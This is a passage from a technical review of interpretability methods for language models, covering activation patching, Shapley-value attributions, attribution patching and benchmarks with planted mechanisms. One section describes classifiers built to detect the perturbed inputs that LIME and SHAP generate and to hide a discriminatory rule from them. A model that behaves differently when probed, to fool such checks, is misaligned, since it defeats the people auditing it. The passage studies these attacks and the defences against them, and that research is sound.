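Noising compares the two values in the upper row, a difference of 0.4. Denoising compares those in the lower row, a difference of 2.0. The interaction is the first difference minus the second:

interaction = (3.0 − 2.6) − (1.0 − (−1.0)) = −1.6

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction, 0.4 = 2.0 − 1.6, and the same identity holds for every component. A negative interaction means that the head matters less when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. With only two parts, the head and the rest of the model, the head's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects, 1.2. The rest of the model gets 2.8, and the two values add up to the whole gap of 4.0.

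The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, follows the same pattern, with 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. Head 6 in the same layer is more extreme. Denoising it raises the logit difference by 1.085, the second-largest effect of any head, but noising it also raises the logit difference, by 0.473, which ranks it 142nd of the 144 heads. Someone with only the noising scores would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

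The interaction arises because the residual stream adds the component's output h to everything that bypassed the component, r, and later layers receive only the sum. The metric is therefore a function Ψ(r + h). Noising and denoising make the same change to h, but at different values of r, so a nonlinear Ψ usually changes by a different amount in each case.

Two simple neurons illustrate this. Let r and h each be 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

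- A neuron outputs r + h − 1, or zero if that is negative. It needs both inputs, so noising h has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. The interaction is +1.
- A neuron outputs r + h, up to a maximum of 1. Either input is enough, so noising has an effect of 0 and denoising has an effect of 1. The interaction is −1.

These are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain the two directions of patching. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, so patching a different component does not avoid the problem.

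The interaction is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if their effects simply add, for example because everything downstream is linear over the relevant range, which is why most test models compiled from hand-written programs have none. Otherwise, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ (size of the change in h) × (size of the change in r) × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

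If the two prompts become more similar and both changes shrink by half, this limit falls to a quarter or less, while the component's own effect falls only by about half. Similar prompts should therefore make noising and denoising agree. The rank correlations between the two, across all heads, mostly fit this explanation:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
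| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing "from the year 17YY to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Scores can agree closely and still miss important heads. When the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition respond similarly to both. Noising then ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. Each score is also a mean over prompts, and the effect can vary widely among them. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

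### Backup heads and joint effects

The effect of noising several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit have about 67 million such subsets. For a pair, the interaction term is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. On the task with years, disabling one early MLP lowered the metric by 0.374, disabling another lowered it by 0.517, and disabling both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216. A positive term for a pair means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as one would expect if their functions overlap.

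Interactions between heads can make a circuit look more important than the set of all heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, since noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

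Backup heads are hard to find with single patches for the same reason. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them by disabling the three name movers together and measuring which other heads then affected the answer. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so a search that keeps only the heads with the highest noising scores would miss some of them.

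Vaidvanathan and colleagues repeated the group experiment with activations from corrupted prompts. When the name movers were disabled, the noising effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup head. Head 2 in layer 11 switched from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But for three of the four heads that resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues had used average activations and measured only direct effects, so the two experiments need not agree. The three heads have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which shows that a negative interaction of this kind does not identify which other heads a head interacts with.

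### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

Kadu and colleagues ask which explanations a set of patches could rule out, whatever the outputs turn out to be. They consider a head A that feeds a head B and summarise each head's output by one number, a and b. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output. If the connection is linear, the pair (a, b) moves along a line b = ma + c. When the experimenter patches B, A stays at its clean value a₀. Single patches therefore reach only two lines, and the term

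(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Adding any multiple of this term to a proposed mechanism leaves all its predictions for single patches unchanged, but alters its predictions for patching both heads together.

The share of dimensions that single patches leave undetermined grows with the number of heads. If the candidate mechanisms are all polynomials of degree three or lower and the connections are linear, this share is 30.0% for two heads and 71.4% for five. Other connections leave less undetermined. In idealised two-head examples, a normalisation step hides only polynomial terms of degree five or higher, and a softmax hides none.

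Kadu and colleagues found that the problem in real models was weak evidence. They analysed 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches never hid a cubic term completely, but in 171 runs the mean square of the term above was more than ten times larger on states reached by joint patches than on states reached by single patches. The researchers planned this analysis after collecting the data.

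They also directly measured the interaction between pairs of heads, A and B. This requires two runs that single patching doesn't include, one with both heads replaced and one with A replaced while B stays at its clean output. They tested name movers in GPT-2 small together with the heads that steer them. Changing a steering head typically altered a name mover's effect by only 2.62%, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. On 24 new prompts, the interactions again stayed within size limits set in advance. A cubic model fitted to the single patches predicted the interactions poorly, with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

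These small interactions are compatible with the value of −2.281 for the strongest name mover, because that value measures its interaction with the entire rest of the model, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head at a time. They also fixed the name mover's output, so their test excludes the steering heads' main function, which is to influence that output.

### What a SHAP score implies about a change to the input

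People often use a feature's score to predict what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline inputs, which is a form of the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the change in output.

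The user has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is the probability of recognising one of the two behaviours, and specificity is the probability of recognising the other, each in the worst case over all models that show that behaviour. Tossing a coin does equally well by these measures.

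The proof is easiest to follow for a model f with one feature and one baseline input. Completeness fixes the score at f(input) − f(baseline), whatever the slope at the input. We can therefore choose any behaviour for f near the input and still give the score any value by changing f farther away. So a model that rises near the input can have the same score as one that falls there.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is +2. Someone who wants a higher output might take the positive score as advice to increase x, but the output is already at its maximum.

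The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values near the input, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the class of models includes functions whose slope can change as needed. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the last condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP describes linear models correctly. Because of the first assumption, the theorem does not directly cover a word that the user can only keep or delete, but a similar argument does. If a word in a two-word prompt changes the metric by −2 on its own and by +2 alongside the other word, its Shapley value is zero, although deleting it from the full prompt would lower the metric by 2.

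Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the scores are more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did on images. The study included no language models, and its version of LIME made small changes to numerical inputs rather than deleting words.

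Another defence of SHAP relies on a proposal by Merrick and Taly (2019), described by Kumar and colleagues, to read the scores as explaining why the model gave this output instead of the output for some reference input. The theorem does not contradict that reading, but people do use the scores to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

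### A feature that decides the output and scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their counterexamples use features with two possible values and treat all inputs as equally likely.

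*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1. The input to explain has both features equal to 1. The value of a set of features is the average output when those features are fixed at their input values and the rest are random.

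| Features held fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley score, the average over the two orders, is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.25. Yet feature 1 guarantees the output by itself, so changing feature 2 would make no difference. Feature 2 gets its credit from other inputs, where feature 1 is 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

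Critics have replied that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counters that earlier advocates of Shapley values had promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. The null-player axiom guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that changes the value of no set, so it does not apply to feature 2, which changes the value of one. The counterexample is therefore consistent with the axiom, but it refutes the common reading of the axiom that a score of zero means a feature did not matter for this output.

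The critics have changed their explanation of what goes wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the average includes sets of features that should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. One possible replacement assigns 1 to every set that guarantees the output and 0 to all others. With this function, feature 1 in the example scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

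No one could compute such a value function for a language model by testing, because confirming that the kept tokens guarantee an answer would require trying every replacement for the others. With ten tokens to replace and a vocabulary of 200,000, there are about 10⁵³ combinations. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that, unless P = NP, scores that respect relevance are hard to compute even for a class of Boolean circuits where ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

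### Copies, products and unrealistic inputs

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections do not depend on a definition of relevance, including one about redundant features. To adapt it to a prompt, suppose a model answers correctly only if it sees both a question and a certain fact, and a correct answer is worth 1. The question and the fact each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If the prompt states the fact twice, the question's score rises to 2/3 and each copy of the fact gets 1/6. The fact's total credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model gives the same answer for the same reason.

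Treating both copies as one part restores the original scores, but the user must first notice the redundancy. Frye and colleagues (2019) suggest using causal knowledge to restrict the orders, so that a feature always comes before its consequences and a redundant consequence gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the user already knows.

If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, SHAP gives each feature half of the output, whatever their values. With values of 10 and 1, the output is 10 and both features score 5. The equal split is defensible because neither feature contributes anything without the other, but it doesn't show which feature the output is more sensitive to. Raising the first by one increases the output by 1, while raising the second by one increases it by 10.

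Either choice of value function has a drawback. If the replacements for removed features are chosen to fit the remaining features, a feature that the model doesn't use can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Adler and colleagues (2018) favour such indirect credit, which can expose a proxy for a protected attribute, whereas Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical. If the replacements are chosen without regard to the remaining features, the model has to process unrealistic inputs, much like prompts with missing words. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

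### What it costs to find the interactions

A sweep in one direction, noising or denoising, cannot separate a component's own effect from its interactions with other components. A second sweep in the other direction gives each component's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, but finding out which components interact requires patching them together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all is manageable. Testing every pair in Llama 3.1 405B would take some eight GPU-years, about as long as patching every edge between its heads. Testing its roughly 700 billion groups of three would take more than 40,000 GPU-years.

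Even testing every pair of components can miss an interaction. If any one of three heads is enough to produce an answer, noising two of them leaves the answer unchanged. Only a search over all 2ⁿ subsets of n components is certain to find every interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods with this guarantee are intractable for the models researchers now care about.

Questions about inputs take just as much compute if they involve many features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries random changes and checks whether the output changes. The test needs about 20,000 evaluations to detect with over 90% probability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The test assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change. Answering a question about one specific edit to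 a prompt takes only two forward passes.

Searching for interactions between components becomes feasible when the experimenter has a specific group of components to test. Once Wang and colleagues suspected that other heads could replace the three name movers, they could disable those three and score the remaining 141 heads again, which takes 141 more patched runs per prompt. The computation grows only with the number of groups tested, but the search finds backups only for the groups the experimenter chose to disable.

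## Tests on models whose right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain which components GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" over "John". The circuit of 26 heads is the best-studied answer, but researchers found it by patching, so it can't serve as an independent check on patching. Similarly, if SHAP gives a word such as "nurse" a high score, there is no record of the word's true contribution to compare it with.

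Some researchers build or alter a model so that they know how it reaches its answers, then check whether an explanation method finds the mechanism they put there. If the method misses a mechanism known to be present, that is strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because a built model may be easier to explain than a trained one.

### A classifier that hides its rule

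In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that base their decisions on a protected attribute such as race. They used tables of personal data, including COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. A correct explanation of such a classifier would rank the protected attribute first.

Each classifier combines a discriminatory rule f, a harmless rule ψ based on an unrelated feature, and a detector that guesses whether a record is real:

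output(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The detector works because LIME and SHAP change features independently. A perturbed record might describe a 19-year-old with twenty earlier convictions, a combination that rarely occurs in real data. The classifier therefore applies the discriminatory rule to real people and the harmless one to most of the records LIME and SHAP generate. Both methods produced innocent-looking explanations of classifiers that used the attribute to discriminate against real applicants and defendants.

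The Shapley axioms show how little of the real rule can remain in the scores. Suppose the detector is perfect and a record has ten features. The value function then follows ψ on every mask except the complete record, where it follows f. By linearity, the scores are those of ψ plus a division of the difference f(x) − ψ(x), which symmetry splits equally among the ten features. Race therefore gets a tenth of the difference, and scores exactly zero if the two rules agree about the person.

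An imperfect detector can also hide the rule from LIME. If the detector misses a random tenth of the perturbed records, LIME fits its surrogate to a mixture of 90% ψ and 10% f. If the two rules are equally strong, the harmless feature's coefficient is about nine times the protected attribute's.

Later work tries to counter the attack. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* uses nearest-neighbour anomaly detection to recognise such classifiers and defend the explanations, and *SHLIME* (2025) looks for more robust variants of LIME and SHAP. These attacks involve tabular data and a classifier built to deceive. But a language model could also respond differently to ordinary English and to fragments such as "The said that", even if nobody designed it to. The scores would then partly describe its response to fragments.

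### Fluent text instead of gaps

One remedy is to make the perturbed text look natural. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words of a sentence fixed and has a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write replacements for the rest. Claude writes 20 altered sentences per explanation, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to change it. As in LIME, the scores then come from a linear surrogate fitted to the classifier's outputs.

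They explained 150 predictions by classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label, rather than with a planted answer. The table gives ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for random scores. Integrated gradients, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input, which requires access to the model's internals.

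| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, with words in groups | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, though integrated gradients did better on two of them by a second measure that penalises credit given to unmarked words. LIME's score of 0.255 is far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. The test may have had LIME explain the wrong class. LIME's standard program explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and class 1 in the grammar dataset means "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences. In the balanced sentiment data, the same mistake would affect half of the sentences, which would fit LIME's score of 0.510. This is only a guess, but the reported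 gains over LIME of 34% to 135% need checking before anyone relies on them.

Agreement with people also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, which may rely on different words than a person would. Claude's judgement also affects the scores, because the procedure preferentially masks words that already seem important and prompts for replacements with a particular effect. When GPT-4.1 wrote the replacements instead, the sentiment score fell from 0.681 to 0.578. The annotators agreed only moderately about hate speech, with a coefficient of 0.46 where 1 is perfect agreement.

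The extra model calls took longer than running a small classifier. One call produced all 20 sentences for an explanation, using an average of 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each. An earlier method that paraphrases freely needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours.

For a very large model, fluent replacements could save time overall. Twenty forward passes through Llama 3.1 405B with 1,000-token prompts take about 40 GPU-seconds, while LIME's default of 5,000 passes takes up to 2.8 GPU-hours. But 20 sentences aren't enough to determine separate scores for hundreds of words. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only short texts.

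### Compiled transformers and InterpBench

Researchers can test activation patching on a transformer built from a program they wrote. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The experimenter knows which component computes each variable in the program, and can check whether patching identifies that component.

Compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out, most of their weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to follow known programs, 85 of them based on Tracr and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Training rewards three things:

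- The network gives the right output.
- If the experimenter replaces a variable with its value from another input, in both the program and the network, the two still agree.
- Replacing a component that has no role in the program leaves the output unchanged.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition, and unassigned components sometimes affected the answer. With the third condition added, the 16 main networks passed the second and third checks on every validation example.

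Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output stays nearly the same. It did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), a comparison that earlier tests on ordinary models had not settled. Attribution patching of connections did poorly, but a version that averages gradients at several points came close to ACDC.

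Most compiled models lack one of the main difficulties of patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction term, the gap between noising and denoising, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them it was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and every pair of inputs, while for the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small it was −2.281. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so patching one affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses another variable that the corrupted prompt changes, for example when it compares two counts.

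Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. A method that confuses a component's own effect with its interactions could therefore pass most of these tests. The measurements cover only the compiled programs, but the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained from them may contain more interactions.

When the right circuit is known, researchers can also test the scores they use to judge circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took known circuits from ten InterpBench tasks and swapped some of their connections for others to make many variants of equal size. They scored each variant by replacing everything outside it and comparing the output probabilities with the full model's. They also measured how often each variant gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

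When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two circuit variants above the better one in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, this happened in 8.4% to 70.2% of pairs. In one task, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the true circuit and a variant. On average, the circuits wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better ones.

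Activations from other prompts did better partly because Geng and colleagues also used them when measuring the answers. Still, the results with zeros show that a search can find the right circuit and then discard it because of the values the experimenter substitutes in the rest of the model.

### Patching along a direction

A component often carries several pieces of information at once, so some researchers patch only one direction in its activation. If v is a vector of length one, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the activations from runs A and B, the patched activation in run B is

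activation_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v along which patching changes the model's answers in the intended way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed through a direction the model does not use. Its smallest example stores a number x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

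Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is zero on every real input. The third unit still holds the old value, so the patch only appears to show where the network stores x.

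They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On Mary-and-John prompts, they searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched once in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the average preference reversed.

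| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP's activation has a large effect, although patching the whole activation has almost none. Most of the effect disappears after removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the effect remains after the same removal. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activation have no effect on its output, so a search can exploit many directions of this kind.

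In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider these results facts about how networks represent information. They apply the check in the table's last row to the small network. Patching along the third unit, which carries x, raises the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, patching raises the output only to 1.8, so the check would reject the correct answer.

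The output is 1.8 only if the shortened vector is left at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length one, as the patching formula requires, raises the output to 5, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. The check can't distinguish the two directions in this network with either scaling, so Wu and colleagues' objection holds, although the example is unusual in having only one output.

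They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the change in logit difference by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task. A patch that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer, but three patches of that size could together reverse a prediction.

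Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch should establish. Any direction that works is a real finding if the aim is to control the output, but one that works only by activating an otherwise inactive unit gives the wrong explanation of how the model normally computes its answer.

### Activations outside the normal range

Patches on whole neurons can also create states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof for two neurons. Suppose that all natural activations, meaning those that inputs produce, lie in a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. If an experimenter tries enough pairs, some patch will land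 outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in real networks. For all three methods they tested, including DAS, the altered activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from one another. This difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

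In one example, a network outputs "A" if any of three units is active. The first two respond to natural A inputs, and the third never responds to a natural input. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs changes the output for both B inputs to "A". One change comes from the first unit, as it would naturally, but the other comes entirely from the third. An experimenter who looks only at the outputs would count both as successes.

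The researchers reduced the problem by training DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with and without the added training. But even a smaller departure from natural activations can activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

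### Planted pathways in trained models

For their benchmark in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit outputs zero unless the activation along one direction exceeds a threshold, which is set just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces. The models therefore answer every benchmark prompt as before, but a patch can push the activation over the threshold and switch the unit on.

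If a patch produces the intended answer with the planted units switched on but not with them off, it depended on those units and succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions on pronoun gender and subject-verb agreement, then measured how well different detectors identify such false successes when they aren't given the locations of the pathways.

The obvious detector measures how far the patched activation is from natural ones. The proposed method instead reruns the patched prompt while keeping every later MLP neuron at the final position within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If the answer loses much of its support, it depended on unnatural activity. This takes one more forward pass per patch, plus a set of natural runs to record the ranges. A variant first moves the combined activity of each layer towards similar natural examples.

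Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a false success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is again chance level. In the last column, every neuron's value stays within its usual range, and only the combination of values is unnatural.

| Detector | Neurons outside their range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
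| Grant and colleagues' test of the unnatural part of the activation | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing neurons into their range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The variant for combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often scores below chance, which means false successes tend to look more natural at the patched position than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger change. Forcing neurons into their ranges works well for the pathways it suits by design, and Liu and Chen treat those cases as a sanity check. The problem of unnatural combinations remains unsolved. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance.

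Results on the benchmark also support Makelov and colleagues' warning about optimised directions. When DAS was trained on gender prompts in models with planted pathways that push neurons outside their range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied on those pathways. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the share was at most 7%, apparently because the natural signal was easier to find. Penalising unnatural later activity during training cut the share for gender in GPT-2 from nearly 100% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

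Ordinary patches of the whole residual stream showed no sign of this problem in the unmodified models. This is evidence only against neurons being outside their range, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes from unnatural combinations. The detectors' scores are also somewhat unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU changed several of them by up to 0.21.

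### From built models to large trained ones

Liu and Chen chose the number, strength and location of the pathways they planted, so their tests show which errors a detector can recognise, but not how often such pathways arise in training. Slack and colleagues likewise showed that a classifier can be built so that SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations of it, but this is little evidence of how often that happens by accident with an ordinary model.

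InterpBench networks are also much simpler than language models. The one for the Mary-and-John task has six layers, each with four heads, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Each network performs a single task, so it has little need to store many features in overlapping directions, as researchers think large models do. Gupta and colleagues found that when components were removed, their networks behaved more like ordinarily trained networks than compiled transformers did, but those ordinary networks were small and learned the same simple tasks.

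The training conditions also discourage backup components, because if one restored the old answer after an activation was replaced, the network would no longer match the program's output. A patching method can therefore do well on InterpBench without being tested on the kind of self-repair that hides important heads in GPT-2 small.

The largest model in any of these tests has about 7 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Llama 3.1 405B. Patching results may be harder to interpret in larger models, since noising and denoising agreed much less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small on Mary-and-John prompts with unrelated names.

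## Experiments that replace exact patching with gradients

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the patching effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is badly wrong for some components. Since 2023, researchers have tried to work out when this happens and how to correct it without running the model separately for each component.

### A straight line in place of a patched run

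Suppose an experimenter noises one component, changing its activation on the clean prompt from a_clean to a_corr. Nothing else about the run changes except through this component, so the metric is a function m(a) of its activation. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight line that has the right slope at the clean activation:

m(a_corr) ≈ m(a_clean) + (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇m(a_clean)

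Subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides gives the estimate:

estimated effect = (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇m(a_clean)

The dot means multiplying each number in the difference by its gradient and adding the products. A negative result means the patch lowers the metric. The clean run supplies a_clean for every component, the corrupted run supplies a_corr, and one backward pass through the clean run supplies all the gradients. To estimate denoising effects, the experimenter takes the gradients from the corrupted run instead.

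*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method from components to edges. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input. All senders to the same receiver share that gradient, so one backward pass is still enough to score every edge.

They also point out that the method cannot work with KL divergence as the metric. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero in the clean run and can never be lower, so the clean run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero.

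### Saturation and cancellation

An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the others, the softmax is saturated, and small changes in the scores barely affect the weights. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components attribution patching missed were inputs to a saturated softmax.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. An attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the correct one is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that token's score minus the other's. The metric is 4 times this weight. The value of s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted prompt.

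- **Exact patching:** the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the effect on the metric is −3.51.
- **Attribution patching:** at s = 6, the metric changes by only 0.0099 per unit of s. Multiplying by the change of −8 gives −0.08.

The estimate is more than 40 times too small. The softmax is not saturated in the corrupted run, and the gradient from that run gives an estimated denoising effect of 3.36, close to the true value of 3.51. Estimates for noising and denoising can therefore differ even when the exact effects are the same size.

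When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can hide the component. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

### Early tests and repairs

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a line fitted to two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation would also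 have a slope of 0.52.

The outlying edges are better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed one of these edges from its clean activation to its corrupted one, the metric rose more and more slowly, so a linear extrapolation from the clean activation overestimated the total change.

Despite the poor fit, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. ACDC tests edges by exact patching, and running it on the edges kept after this fast ranking improved the result further.

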